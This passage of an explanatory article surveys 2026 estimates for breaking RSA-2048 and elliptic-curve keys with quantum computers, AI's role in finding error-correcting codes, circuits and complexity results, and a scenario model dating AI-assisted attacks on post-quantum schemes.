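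The next step adds error correction. In the surface code, the standard method, a logical qubit is a square grid of d × d physical qubits, plus about as many again that check their neighbours for errors, or roughly 2d² in all. The number d is the code distance. If physical operations fail once in a thousand times, a common approximation for the chance that a logical qubit fails during one round of checks is

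0.1 × 10^(−(d+1)/2)

so raising d by 2 makes failures ten times rarer.

Suppose a round takes a microsecond and the whole attack takes five days. That is 432 billion rounds, or 48 billion in each of the nine runs. With 1,435 logical qubits, each run has about 7 × 10^13 chances to fail. At d = 27, each has a 10^−15 probability of causing a failure, so about 7% of runs fail, which is acceptable. Each logical qubit then needs 2 × 27² = 1,458 physical qubits, so the machine needs about 2.1 million. Gidney's figure is below one million because the design packs idle logical qubits more densely.

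The running time is the number of Toffoli gates multiplied by the time each one takes. At 67.5 rounds per gate, a figure chosen here to match Gidney's running time, 6.4 billion gates take five days.

An attack can run on a smaller quantum computer if it needs fewer logical qubits, or fewer physical qubits for each logical qubit. Using fewer gates mostly makes the attack faster, though it also saves some physical qubits. A tenfold cut in gates would allow the code distance d to fall only from 27 to 25, which would save 14% of the physical qubits.

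### From 20 million qubits to 11,000

In 2019 Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that 20 million physical qubits could break RSA-2048 in eight hours. Their circuit used about 6,200 logical qubits, because it did arithmetic on numbers as long as the key. Clémence Chevignard, Pierre-Alain Fouque and André Schrottenloher later replaced this with arithmetic modulo thousands of small primes, which needs far fewer qubits but many more gates. Gidney's 2025 estimate builds on their method. The Quantum Insider's *Google Researcher Lowers Quantum Bar to Crack RSA Encryption* (2025) notes that the machine would need to run continuously for five days. Both estimates assume a flat grid of fast qubits linked only to their neighbours, so the twentyfold reduction in qubits comes from better design and a longer run.

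The 2026 proposals also change the hardware. They use quantum low-density parity-check (qLDPC) codes, which store many logical qubits in one block but need links between distant physical qubits. Quantum Computing Report credits these codes for the Pinnacle design from February 2026, which needs about 100,000 physical qubits.

In March, Cain, Xu and colleagues (2026) lowered the estimated number of qubits further in *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*. The team, from Caltech and the startup Oratomic, proposed a machine made of neutral atoms held in place by laser beams. The beams can move the atoms to bring any two qubits together, but moving and measuring atoms is slow. The team assumed that each round of checks would take a millisecond, a thousand times longer than on Gidney's machine.

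*Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (October 2026) gives an estimate for a third kind of hardware, cat qubits. These are superconducting circuits that suppress one of the two main types of error by themselves, which leaves less for the error-correcting code to correct.

| Estimate for RSA-2048 | Physical qubits | Hardware | Round of checks | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | Flat grid, surface code | 1 microsecond | 8 hours |
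| Gidney, 2025 | Under 1 million | Flat grid, surface code | 1 microsecond | 5 days |
| Pinnacle, February 2026 | 98,000 | qLDPC codes in small blocks | 1 microsecond | 1 month |
| Caltech and Oratomic, smallest | 11,033 | Neutral atoms, qLDPC codes | 1 millisecond | About 120 years |
| Caltech and Oratomic, balanced | 13,255 | Neutral atoms, qLDPC codes | 1 millisecond | About 30 years |
| Caltech and Oratomic, fastest | 102,000 | Neutral atoms, qLDPC codes | 1 millisecond | 97 days |
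| Cat qubits, October 2026 | 22,593 | Cat qubits | Not compared | 3.14 days |

The 120-year figure comes from Physics World's *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers*. An attack that slow is not practical, so the relevant neutral-atom figure for RSA-2048 is about 100,000 qubits. That design is also more speculative. Maria Violaris of Oxford Quantum Circuits told Physics World that the smallest design mostly assumes capabilities that laboratories have demonstrated separately, whereas the fastest needs future innovation. Slow hardware is also a problem for Pinnacle's codes, which need 1.1 million qubits and a year at a millisecond per round.

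Elliptic-curve keys are shorter than RSA keys, so the circuit that breaks them needs far fewer gates. For a 256-bit curve, Cain and colleagues estimate 264 days with 11,961 atoms or 10 days with about 26,000. On the same day, Google published an estimate of 18 minutes for a machine with 500,000 superconducting qubits. Half of that computation depends only on the curve, so an attacker could do it in advance and finish in nine minutes once a target appears. A Bitcoin transaction takes about ten minutes on average, which would leave just enough time to steal the funds. If these estimates are right, quantum computers will break elliptic curves before they break RSA-2048.

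### AI and the error-correcting codes

Members of the Caltech and Oratomic team say AI was instrumental. Robert Huang told Ostrovsky (2026), in *AI Helped Spark a Quantum Breakthrough. The World 'Is Not Prepared'*, that the team's key algorithms at first performed about 1,000 times worse. Huang then tried OpenEvolve, an open-source tool in which language models repeatedly rewrite a program and the best versions are kept for the next round. It went through thousands of ideas and combined earlier results in a way Huang had not expected. Huang thinks the team would have tried a few ideas and given up without it. The researchers spent months verifying what it found. John Preskill, a co-author, said people still drove the work by asking the right questions.

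According to the draft paper's appendix, four new codes came from a computer search assisted by a large language model, although Ostrovsky writes that the paper does not mention AI. Readers can see what the search contributed from how the codes are built.

Each code is defined by a small table of whole numbers, which specify how far to shift groups of qubits before checking them against each other. For the largest code, the table has three rows and seven columns, with entries from 0 to 90, so there are about 10^41 possible tables. Every table gives a code with 5,278 physical qubits and at least 1,456 logical qubits, and the table the search found gives 1,480 logical qubits. The high density, fewer than four physical qubits for each logical one, is therefore a property of the whole family of codes, which people had invented years earlier. The search had to find a table whose code also corrects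 enough errors.

Cain and colleagues put the distance of this code at no more than 24. They found that limit by searching for small errors the code would miss, so the true distance could be lower. Their failure rates are also partly extrapolated, because failures at the required level are too rare to simulate.

Not all of the hundredfold saving in atoms that Ostrovsky describes is due to AI. Pinnacle had already reached 98,000 qubits in February, so the new design reduced the best figure for RSA-2048 by a factor of nine at most. Part of that reduction comes from the atoms' ability to move, and it comes with a much longer run. AI's contribution may still have been decisive if, as Huang believes, the design would not have worked without it.

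IBM Research has also used a language model to write programs that generate error-correcting codes. One of these codes stores 50 logical qubits in 288 physical ones, compared with a previous record of 16 for that family of codes, according to Quantum Computing Report. Its distance is only 8, far too low for a computation as long as Shor's algorithm. Researchers have yet to test the codes on real hardware.

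### AI and the circuits

Circuits suit AI search because an ordinary computer can test them, although it cannot simulate the whole of Shor's algorithm. Nearly all the gates in these circuits do plain arithmetic. If the input is a definite number instead of a superposition, every qubit stays a definite 0 or 1, apart from a sign that the testing program can track. In *Leveraging verifiable structure in quantum circuits to find more efficient compilations*, Khattar, Rubin and colleagues (2026) calculate that a circuit that passes 10,240 random tests without an error almost certainly fails on less than 1% of inputs. The test inputs depend on a fingerprint of the circuit file, so nobody can tailor a circuit to them.

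Google used this method for its elliptic-curve estimate. It kept the circuits secret but released the testing software and a cryptographic proof that the circuits had passed its tests. Outsiders turned the software into a public contest, ECDSA.Fail, to find a better circuit for adding two points on Bitcoin's curve, the step that accounts for most of the attack's computation. More than 100 people entered, most of them without a background in quantum computing, and their AI coding agents roughly halved the number of Toffoli gates. Gidney, who worked on Google's paper, had not expected the secret to last, because announcing a hidden solution attracts people to the problem.

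Trail of Bits' *Quantum reversible EC point-addition for secp256k1* lists two Google circuits, one with 1,175 qubits and 2.7 million Toffolis and one with 1,425 qubits and 2.1 million Toffolis. The leading contest entry uses 1,227 qubits and about 723,000 Toffolis, according to *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (2026). The contest task is simpler than a real attack because one of the two points is fixed in advance. *ECDSA.Fail* (2026) describes a version that removes this restriction, which adds 11 qubits and about 30% more Toffolis. If the leading entry needed the same additions, it would use about 940,000 Toffolis, less than half of Google's lower figure. On the neutral-atom machine that takes 264 days, halving the gates would save about 132 days but no qubits.

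Li and colleagues did something similar for RSA-2048 in their November paper. They fixed the goal, the permitted error and the tests, and used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to search for better circuits. Gidney's circuit handles roughly 20,000 small primes one at a time, looking up precomputed values in a table for each. The new circuits do one lookup for each batch of up to 24 primes. Larger batches need fewer lookups but more qubits, because each prime in a batch needs its own workspace of 26 or 27 qubits.

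| Circuit for RSA-2048 | Logical qubits | Toffolis (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Gidney, smallest version | 1,323 | 10.96 |
| GPT-6 Astra, smallest version | 1,306 | 6.29 |
| Gidney, published version | 1,435 | 6.39 |
| GPT-6 Astra, batches of 2 | 1,359 | 4.58 |
| GPT-6 Astra, batches of 22 | 2,433 | 0.98 |

The saving in gates is large, but the number of logical qubits in the smallest circuit falls by only 17, from 1,323 to 1,306. Getting below a billion Toffoli gates takes 70% more qubits than Gidney's published version uses. In the surface-code example above, the machine would then need 3.5 million physical qubits instead of 2.1 million, and would run for about 18 hours instead of five days.

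Even that may be optimistic, because the circuits with large batches use nearly 90 simpler two-qubit gates for every Toffoli, compared with about 13 in the smallest circuit, and Li and colleagues do not estimate physical qubits. The result could bring forward the day when quantum computers break encryption, as Infosecurity Magazine reported, but mainly by shortening the attack once a machine exists.

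The tests caught mistakes by the model. One candidate gave correct outputs but left out a sign flip. This omission makes no difference when the circuit runs on its own but could cause errors if another qubit switched it on and off. A small trial missed another bug because the 624 primes happened to divide evenly into batches of 13. Random tests could not detect overflows that occur about once in ten billion cases, so the researchers bounded those mathematically.

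Sharma and Lau (2026) found the central idea, sharing lookups between primes, at about the same time. *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* reports 46% fewer Toffolis than Gidney's method at 1,806 qubits. GPT-6 Astra's larger savings come from combining this idea with several others that keep the workspace small. AI agents have also written machine-checked versions of older estimates, in *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026), which make the figures more trustworthy but don't lower them.

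### Learned decoders

A decoder is the program that uses each round of checks to work out which errors have occurred. A more accurate decoder lets the same qubits tolerate more noise. In 2024 Google DeepMind tested AlphaQubit, a neural-network decoder, on data from Google's Sycamore chip. AlphaQubit made 6% fewer errors than the most accurate conventional decoder, which is too slow for practical use, and 30% fewer than a leading fast decoder.

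Making failures 30% rarer saves few qubits. In the surface-code example, failures become ten times rarer each time d rises by 2, so a 30% reduction is equivalent to raising d by about 0.3, which would otherwise take about 2% more physical qubits. The Sycamore data covered only distances 3 and 5, and the gain might compound as codes get larger, in which case the saving at d = 27 would be about 10%. The Caltech and Oratomic estimate does not depend on learned decoders, because its simulations use a conventional one.

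Decoders also have to keep up with the quantum computer. *Quantinuum Demonstrates Real-Time GPU Decoding During Quantum Computation* (Ur Rehman, 2026) reports that in December 2026, Quantinuum ran an error-corrected computation on its Helios computer while Nvidia graphics processors decoded the errors in real time. Chips designed largely for AI can therefore decode errors in real time, whether or not the decoder is a neural network.

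### Fewer qubits on paper, or more in the laboratory

Better codes and circuits do not add qubits to a real machine, and AI has had no measured effect on building hardware comparable to its effect on codes and circuits. Jeff Thompson, a Princeton physicist who runs a competing company, told Ostrovsky that it is "very easy" to shrink the computer on paper by assuming better qubits. Caltech itself says that enlarging atom arrays while keeping errors low will take further technological advances.

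The date of an attack depends on both how fast quantum computers grow and how large a computer the attack needs. If the required size falls tenfold, the attack arrives earlier by the time the hardware would have taken to grow tenfold. Scenario models use this relationship to convert such reductions into years.

This reply is sound for reductions in physical qubits, but most of AI's measured savings are in gates. There may also be little room left to reduce physical qubits. Cain and colleagues think denser codes could halve the number of atoms again, but expect much larger reductions to require smaller circuits or more accurate hardware. Fewer gates would help most where running time is the obstacle, as it is for the smallest neutral-atom machines. But those machines can hold at most 1,480 logical qubits in memory, too few for the circuits with under a billion Toffoli gates. The 1,359-qubit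 circuit would fit and would shorten the 30-year attack on RSA-2048 to a little over 20 years.

The largest array of neutral atoms has 6,100, more than half the number in the smallest design, but it has not performed any calculations, according to Quanta Magazine (2026). The largest system to carry out error-corrected operations of every type that Shor's algorithm needs had about 500 atoms, according to Cain and colleagues in March. It would need about 50 times as many atoms for the ten-day attack on elliptic curves and 200 times as many for the 97-day attack on RSA-2048. Its rounds of checks also took several milliseconds rather than one. Google's best superconducting chip, Willow, has 105 qubits, and Google's own attack would need nearly 5,000 times as many.

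Hardware improved during 2026. In June, Atom Computing (2026) announced that, over many rounds of error correction, errors on its neutral-atom machine fell as it used more physical qubits per logical qubit. Quantinuum's December result added real-time decoding during a computation. An attack requires thousands of logical and physical qubits running without interruption for days, and neither result comes close to that.

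Several of the neutral-atom paper's authors founded Oratomic, which aims to build a useful quantum computer by the end of the decade (Oratomic, 2026). They have a commercial interest in that forecast, although its chief executive, Dolev Bluvstein, calls it plausible but not guaranteed. Google's researchers warn that progress may not be gradual, because it depends on overcoming barriers to scaling. The number of working qubits could therefore stay low for years and then rise quickly.

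## Whether hard problems for public-key encryption must exist

When an attack breaks one public-key scheme, users can move to another, but this would not help if secure public-key encryption is impossible. Nobody has ruled that out, because nobody has proved that any of the problems behind public-key encryption is hard. In October 2026 AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 27-year-old conjecture about hard problems, so other unproven beliefs about hardness look less certain than they did. But proving that all public-key encryption must fail would take far more than the results of 2026.

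### Impagliazzo's five worlds

P is the set of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the set whose solutions it can check in polynomial time. Quanta Magazine's *Which Computational Universe Do We Live In?* (2022) gives the example of packing suitcases. Anyone can see whether everything fits, but finding an arrangement that works may take many attempts. Finding a secret key is also in NP, since an attacker can quickly check a guess against the public key. Most experts believe P and NP are different, but no one has proved it.

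In 1995 Russell Impagliazzo of UC San Diego described five worlds we might live in, depending on which problems are hard.

| World | What is hard | What cryptography exists |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | Nothing in NP, because P = NP | Almost none |
| Heuristica | Some problems, but only in cases too rare to find | Almost none |
| Pessiland | Cases that are easy to produce, but not together with their solutions | Almost none |
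| Minicrypt | Reversing certain functions that are easy to compute | Ciphers, hash functions and signatures |
| Cryptomania | Also, working out a key that two strangers agree on in public | All of these and public-key encryption |

In the first three worlds, the main cipher that would still work is the one-time pad, whose secret key is as long as the message. Pessiland has hard problems, but a codemaker can't use them because codes need problems that the key's owner can solve and nobody else can. A proof that P and NP are different would rule out only Algorithmica, so most cryptography could still be impossible.

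In Minicrypt, there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse, and they are enough to build digital signatures. To prepare to sign a single yes or no, Alice picks two random numbers, applies the function to each and publishes the two results. She then reveals the first number to sign "yes" or the second to sign "no". Anyone can check her answer by applying the function to the revealed number and comparing the result with the published one, but a forger would have to reverse the function. Longer messages need more pairs of numbers. NIST's hash-based signature standard, SLH-DSA, extends this idea to sign many messages with one key.

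Public-key encryption and key exchange would be impossible in Minicrypt, but digital signatures based on hash functions would still work. Software updates could rely on them, and so could cryptocurrencies once they had replaced their elliptic-curve signatures.

### The argument that we live in Minicrypt

*AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*, a September 2026 guest commentary in AI Frontiers, suggests that any structure regular enough to let strangers agree on a secret may also be regular enough to let an eavesdropper find it. One-way functions are plentiful, because almost any thorough scrambling of the input seems to produce one, and it would be surprising if a single trick broke them all. Public-key encryption needs much more orderly functions, and people have found only a few families of them. Shor's algorithm already breaks two of these families in principle, and an ordinary PC broke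 SIKE, another public-key scheme, in about an hour.

The commentary quotes the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, who could imagine aliens with enough mathematics to break all public-key cryptography, but not symmetric ciphers, which are "so much nonlinear muddle". It suggests that AI systems might become that good at mathematics. Companies could train them on weakened schemes and raise the difficulty with each generation.

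If they succeeded, two people who had never met could no longer start a private conversation on Signal without trusting a third party. They might have to meet and scan a code from each other's phones. For websites, AI Frontiers describes a trusted intermediary that would send a fresh key to the browser and the site. Each user would share a long-term key with the intermediary, probably stored on a physical object like a SIM card. The intermediary could read all the traffic, and a government could order it to do so. That would be harder if the role were split among five providers in different countries, with any three having to cooperate to construct a key.

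### How well the argument holds up

A theorem supports the claim that key exchange needs structure. In the 1970s Ralph Merkle devised a key exchange that needs only a one-way function. Alice sends a million puzzles, each containing a label and a key and taking a million steps to solve. Bob solves one at random and sends back its label, so both have the same key. An eavesdropper doesn't know which puzzle Bob chose and has to solve about half of them, which takes 500 billion steps. That is far more work than Alice or Bob did, but a machine doing a billion steps a second would finish in about eight minutes.

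Impagliazzo and Steven Rudich showed in 1989 that protocols of this general kind, which compute the function without using its inner workings, give the honest users at most a polynomial advantage over the eavesdropper. Later researchers proved that Merkle's protocol is about the best possible, because the eavesdropper never needs much more than the square of the users' effort to break such a protocol. To do better, a protocol must use some special structure, as RSA and LWE do.

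No theorem shows that such structure always helps the eavesdropper too. Factoring and discrete logarithms share a weakness, because Shor's algorithm reduces both to finding a period. Nobody has found a common weakness behind the other failures. The attack on SIKE used extra information that the scheme published about its secret. The attack on HAWK used a symmetry that does not help against Falcon, let alone ML-KEM. HAWK is also a signature scheme, and signatures can exist in Minicrypt, so its failure is little evidence about whether secure key exchange can exist. AI Frontiers also counts McEliece among the failures, based on preliminary estimates for an unconfirmed attack.

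The small number of known families may mean that few exist or that few people have looked for them. AI systems could search for new families as well as attack the known ones. The MIT cryptographer Vinod Vaikuntanathan, whom Knodel quotes, wants to put considerable resources into both.

Proving that we live in Minicrypt would be harder than breaking every scheme now in use. It would require a proof that one-way functions exist, which would imply that P and NP are different, and an attack on every possible key exchange, including those that nobody has invented. The attacks of 2026 each exploit the details of particular schemes, so they are not early versions of a universal attack.

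AI Frontiers also makes a weaker claim that is easier to defend: if AI broke schemes faster than new ones came into general use, users would be about as exposed as in Minicrypt, even if some undiscovered scheme were perfectly secure. It cites NIST's estimate that a new algorithm takes 10 to 20 years to reach general use.

A hybrid gives less protection if its schemes could share a weakness. NPR reports that the Cryptography Incident Review Group recommends combining schemes based on different mathematical foundations. Suppose two schemes each have a 10% chance of being broken within a decade. If the breaks are independent, the chance that both schemes are broken is 1%. If every break comes from one discovery that defeats both, the chance is 10%, and the hybrid is no safer than either scheme alone.

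### Hardness as a property of the problem

*Why AI Cannot Break Modern Encryption* argues the opposite. AI runs on ordinary chips and has the same limits as any other program, so however intelligent it is, it can't find a fast algorithm for a problem that has none. This is correct, but it doesn't show which problems have no fast algorithm. The article's claim that AI has produced no new algorithms for these problems is out of date.

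If a fast attack on RSA is mathematically possible, it was possible before anyone looked for it. When OpenAI and Anthropic announced in December 2026 that they had found weaknesses in widely used cryptography, they wrote that these "have always existed". AI can change only the date when people discover an attack, and whether a migration finishes in time depends on that date.

Nobody has proved that RSA, elliptic curves or LWE resist all fast algorithms. Such a proof would have to cover every possible method, including those no one has thought of. Mathematicians have instead proved reductions, which compare the difficulty of two problems, and lower bounds that apply only to certain families of algorithms.

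Oded Regev's reduction shows that anyone who could solve LWE for randomly chosen keys could also use a quantum computer to solve the hardest cases of certain lattice problems. This addresses the danger in Heuristica, where hard cases exist but random ones are easy. But the reduction protects LWE only if those lattice problems are hard.

Reductions are also less informative about real key sizes than about how the difficulty of an attack grows as keys get longer. Suppose a reduction turns any attack on a scheme into a solution to an older problem, but the solution takes 2^100 times as long as the attack. If the older problem needs 2^150 operations, the reduction rules out only attacks that take fewer than 2^50 operations, a bound far too low to guarantee security.

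The closest vector problem asks for the lattice point nearest to a given point. LWE is a special case in which the given point lies unusually near the lattice. According to *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* (Aaronson, 2026), an OpenAI model proved in August 2026 that even approximate answers to the closest vector problem are NP-hard to find, where the permitted error is a factor that grows as a power of the dimension. NP-hard means that a fast method for finding them could be used to solve every problem in NP quickly.

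This does not prove lattice cryptography secure, even if P and NP are different. Older theorems show that the problem is very unlikely to be NP-hard once the permitted approximation factor exceeds roughly the square root of the dimension, or about 23 in dimension 512. Regev's reduction bases the hardness of LWE on lattice problems with factors larger than the dimension itself, so NP-hardness proofs are not expected for those problems.

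Lower bounds for restricted families of algorithms go further in one respect, because they do not depend on an unproved assumption. One is Shoup's theorem for elliptic curves, which covers algorithms that only add and compare points. Infobae's *Científico cree casi seguro que laboratorios de IA guardan hallazgos* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic published another on November 24, 2026, a proof that VP differs from VNP, which is an algebraic counterpart of P versus NP. It shows that some formulas that are easy to write down need more than a polynomial number of additions and multiplications to evaluate. The theorem leaves P versus NP open because an ordinary program can also inspect individual bits and choose its next step based on them. It does show that AI can prove problems hard as well as find faster ways to solve them.

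### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns 3SAT, a standard problem in NP. The input is a list of conditions, each with at most three variables, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The task is to decide whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every condition holds. With n variables, there are 2^n settings to try.

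In 1999 Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured that the work needed to solve 3SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables, n. Formally, for some constant ε greater than zero, no algorithm solves every 3SAT problem in about 2^(εn) steps. If the conjecture is true, better algorithms could reduce the exponent, but it would still grow in proportion to n.

Internal models at OpenAI and Anthropic each found a counterexample on October 16, 2026, according to Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026). The companies published them ten days later with proofs in Lean. Brunner and colleagues give the running time of both algorithms as

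2^( O( n × log log n / √(log n) ) )

The fraction shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below εn for any fixed ε, but the fraction shrinks extremely slowly. If the constant hidden by the O is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, the algorithm is faster than trying every choice only above 65,536 variables. At 2^100 variables, the exponent is still about two-thirds of n.

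The real constants are far worse. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* calculates that, on problems with as many conditions as variables, Anthropic's algorithm overtakes the best older methods only at about 2^420 conditions, even after improvements. The observable universe has roughly 2^266 atoms. The paper also proves that no algorithm in a broad class containing Anthropic's can be useful at realistic sizes. The theorem does not cover OpenAI's algorithm from the same month, although that algorithm's crossover point is also astronomical, and it does not rule out a practical algorithm of a third kind.

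The direct effect on cryptography is small. RSA never relied on the hypothesis, because the number field sieve already factors numbers in subexponential time. Ryan Williams of MIT asked OpenAI early on whether encryption systems were affected, and Tamindir reports that the company had checked and was reasonably sure they were not. Researchers have since used the result to find slightly faster attacks on lattices and elliptic curves, but only for enormous keys.

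Most of the theory built on the hypothesis also still holds. Brunner and colleagues propose going back to a weaker conjecture from 1990, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which implies that no algorithm solves 3SAT in 2^(n^c) steps for any fixed c below 1. The new algorithms do not contradict this. Many results based on the old hypothesis still hold under the weaker one, with a slightly lower exponent.

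The refutation matters more as evidence about expert opinion, though experts disagreed about the hypothesis. The News' *AI models challenge one of Computer Science's biggest assumptions* reports that Paturi was surprised, while Williams had long doubted it and felt vindicated. Two other old conjectures were refuted in the same month, also with the help of an Anthropic model. One concerned 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the new method takes about n^1.9992 steps instead of n², which would save about 1% for a million numbers, ignoring constants.

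In each case the experts were wrong about the exact rate of growth but right about which problems are feasible at the sizes people use. Public-key encryption depends on the second belief.

### The Unique Games Conjecture and P versus NP

By contrast, OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, released on October 6, 2026, shows that certain problems are hard if P and NP are different. The conjecture is about equations of the form x − y = b, with arithmetic that wraps around at a prime p. For example, when p = 5, at most two of the equations x − y = 1, y − z = 1 and x − z = 3 can hold, because adding the first two gives x − z = 2, which contradicts the third. Under the theorem, even if some choice of values satisfies 99% of the equations, finding one that satisfies just 1% is NP-hard when p is large enough.

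LWE also involves finding the unknowns in a set of equations that almost agree. But the theorem is about the hardest sets of equations, whereas ML-KEM uses randomly generated equations with a hidden solution. A problem can be hard in the worst case and easy for nearly every random key, as in Heuristica. The proof therefore provides no new evidence that LWE is hard.

The October release did not include a proof that P and NP are different. Aaronson writes that OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems and solved roughly a tenth of them, and he does not attribute the absence of a P versus NP result to a lack of trying. In June, Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, predicted on the blog Computational Complexity (2026) that neither people nor machines would settle the question in his lifetime. He repeated the prediction on December 3, after the proofs about VP and VNP.

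### Why even P = NP would not settle the cost

If P = NP, every public-key scheme would have a polynomial-time attack, and so would every cipher whose key is much shorter than its messages. The attack might still be too slow to use, as Fortnow noted in the December entry on Computational Complexity (2026). Suppose recovering a key means solving a 3SAT problem with a million variables. An n^3 algorithm would need 10^18 steps, which a thousand machines doing a billion steps a second each would finish in under two weeks. An n^6 algorithm would need 10^36 steps, or about 2^120, which is roughly the core-SVP estimate for ML-KEM-512.

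A proof that P = NP might not supply a usable program. In 1973 Leonid Levin described a method that runs all possible programs side by side, gives the shorter ones more time and checks every answer. If P = NP, this method already finds secret keys in polynomial time. But a fast program 100 bytes (800 bits) long would get only about one part in 2^800 of the computing time, so someone would still have to find that program to break keys in practice.

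RSA and elliptic curves could also be broken without P = NP. If ordinary computers could efficiently solve every problem that quantum computers can (P = BQP), they could solve factoring and discrete logarithms in polynomial time. According to thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, a claim that a proof of P = BQP existed spread online in early December 2026, and Mark Chen of OpenAI denied it.

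Even a proof of exponential hardness would not guarantee that real keys are safe. An attack on LWE that took 2^(n/10) steps for n unknowns would still be exponential, but it would break ML-KEM-512, which has 512 unknowns, in about 2^51 steps, or a month on one machine doing a billion steps a second.

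## A scenario model that puts dates on AI-assisted attacks

Predicting when a practical break will happen requires assumptions about how fast quantum hardware and AI research will improve, and how much each will help an attacker. The EnQuanta scenario model, which Grover and colleagues published in July 2026 and revised in September, expresses these assumptions as equations that anyone can rerun with other values. On its most aggressive settings, an attack on ML-KEM-1024 becomes feasible in 2032. Without advanced AI, the attack does not become feasible until after 2046.

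All the authors have ties to EnQuanta, a company that sells post-quantum and "crypto-agile" products, which can switch quickly from one cryptographic scheme to another. The paper discloses this interest and recommends the kind of product EnQuanta sells. EnQuanta's marketing piece *Understanding the Post-Quantum & AI Threat* compares the danger to thousands of cryptographers with IQs above 1600 working around the clock. The paper rejects intelligence scores as meaningless at that level and derives no dates from them. The authors know of no break of ML-KEM or ML-DSA, and they describe their dates as conditional scenario outputs, not forecasts.

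### The capability equation

For each scheme the model tracks a capability, C, which is the number of powers of ten by which the running time of an attack has fallen since 2026. It adds a hardware part and a software part:

C = α × H + β × S

H stands for growth in quantum hardware and S for progress in cryptanalysis. The couplings α and β set how strongly each affects a given scheme. RSA-2048 has a hardware coupling of 0.92, because a large enough quantum computer will break it with Shor's algorithm. The hardware coupling is only 0.05 for ML-KEM-1024 and 0.04 for ML-DSA-44.

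The hardware driver compounds at 20% a year:

H = 0.34 × (1.2^(t − 2026) − 1) / 0.2

The software driver combines slow, steady human progress with a faster contribution from AI:

S = 0.04 × (t − 2026) + B × (r^(t − 2028) − 1) / (r − 1)

The AI term stays at zero until 2028, when the model assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, meaning AI that can do general research at human level or above. That date comes from public statements by AI developers. B is the size of AI's contribution after one year, and r is the rate at which it compounds. The four scenarios, called tracks, differ in B, r and the software couplings.

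| Track | r | B | β for RSA-2048 | β for ML-KEM-1024 | β for ML-DSA-44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no AGI | 1.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, low | 1.10 | 0.16 | 1.15 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 2, moderate | 1.17 | 0.26 | 1.75 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| 3, high | 1.30 | 0.30 | 2.55 | 1.45 | 1.18 |

The hash-based signature scheme SLH-DSA and the cipher AES-256 have a software coupling of zero on every track. Earlier drafts gave dates for both, but these were withdrawn because no known line of attack supported them.

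Every scheme starts with an attack time of 10^10 seconds, or about 317 years. The crossover year arrives when this falls to one month, about 2.6 million seconds. The difference is 3.585 orders of magnitude, a factor of roughly 3,850. A formula then turns capability into a percentage:

feasibility = 100 / (1 + e^(−(C − 3.585) / 0.85))

At a capability of 3.585 the result is 50%. An attack time of eight and a half months gives 25%, and three and a half days gives 75%. The formula only converts a running time to a percentage. It doesn't estimate the odds that anyone will find an attack, although the paper's introduction describes the crossover as a "50% likelihood".

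### ML-KEM-1024 on the fastest track

On Track 3, ML-KEM-1024 crosses over at 2032.3, which is 6.3 years after the model's starting point and 4.3 years after AGI arrives. The calculation takes three steps:

- **Hardware:** 1.2^6.3 is 3.15, so H is 0.34 × 2.15 / 0.2, or about 3.66.
- **Software:** human progress contributes 0.04 × 6.3, or 0.25. Since 1.3^4.3 is 3.09, AI contributes 0.30 × 2.09 / 0.30, or 2.09. Together S is about 2.34.
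- **Capability:** 0.05 × 3.66 + 1.45 × 2.34 is 0.18 + 3.40, or about 3.58, which reaches the threshold to within rounding.

AI accounts for about 85% of the total, human cryptanalysis for 10% and hardware for 5%. The 2032 date is therefore almost entirely a statement about what AI will do after 2028. These are the crossover years for all the schemes:

| Scheme | Track 0 | Track 1 | Track 2 | Track 3 |
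|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-2048 | 2032.5 | 2031.4 | 2030.5 | 2029.9 |
| ML-KEM-1024 | None by 2046 | 2045.9 | 2035.0 | 2032.3 |
| ML-DSA-44 | None by 2046 | None by 2046 | 2035.9 | 2032.9 |
| SLH-DSA and AES-256 | None by 2046 | None by 2046 | None by 2046 | None by 2046 |

The hybrid of X25519 and ML-KEM-768 gets the same dates as ML-KEM-1024, because the model uses the same lattice couplings for both and X25519 is broken earlier. For RSA, AI changes the date by less than three years. For the lattice schemes, the two stronger AI tracks bring the crossover forward from the late 2040s to the 2030s.

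Grover and colleagues also ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation with randomly varied inputs. They varied the growth rates, the AGI onset year and the couplings, the last by up to 25% either way. Each row below summarises 40,000 runs.

| Scheme and track | Earliest 10% of runs | Median | Latest 10% of runs | Share by 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-2048, no AGI | By 2031.8 | 2033.0 | After 2034.5 | 95% |
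| RSA-2048, Track 3 | By 2029.8 | 2030.5 | After 2031.2 | 100% |
| ML-KEM-1024, no AGI | By 2044.5 | 2048.8 | After 2055.8 | 0% |
| ML-KEM-1024, Track 2 | By 2034.5 | 2035.8 | After 2037.5 | 28% |
| ML-KEM-1024, Track 3 | By 2032.0 | 2033.0 | After 2034.5 | 98% |
| ML-DSA-44, Track 3 | By 2032.5 | 2033.8 | After 2035.0 | 91% |

The 98% for ML-KEM-1024 is the share of runs that cross over by 2035 if Track 3 is broadly right. The model includes no probabilities for the tracks themselves, so the overall chance depends on how likely a reader thinks each one is. Someone who gave Track 3 a 5% chance and Track 2 a 10% chance, and expected no early break otherwise, would put the overall chance of a crossover by 2035 at about 8%.

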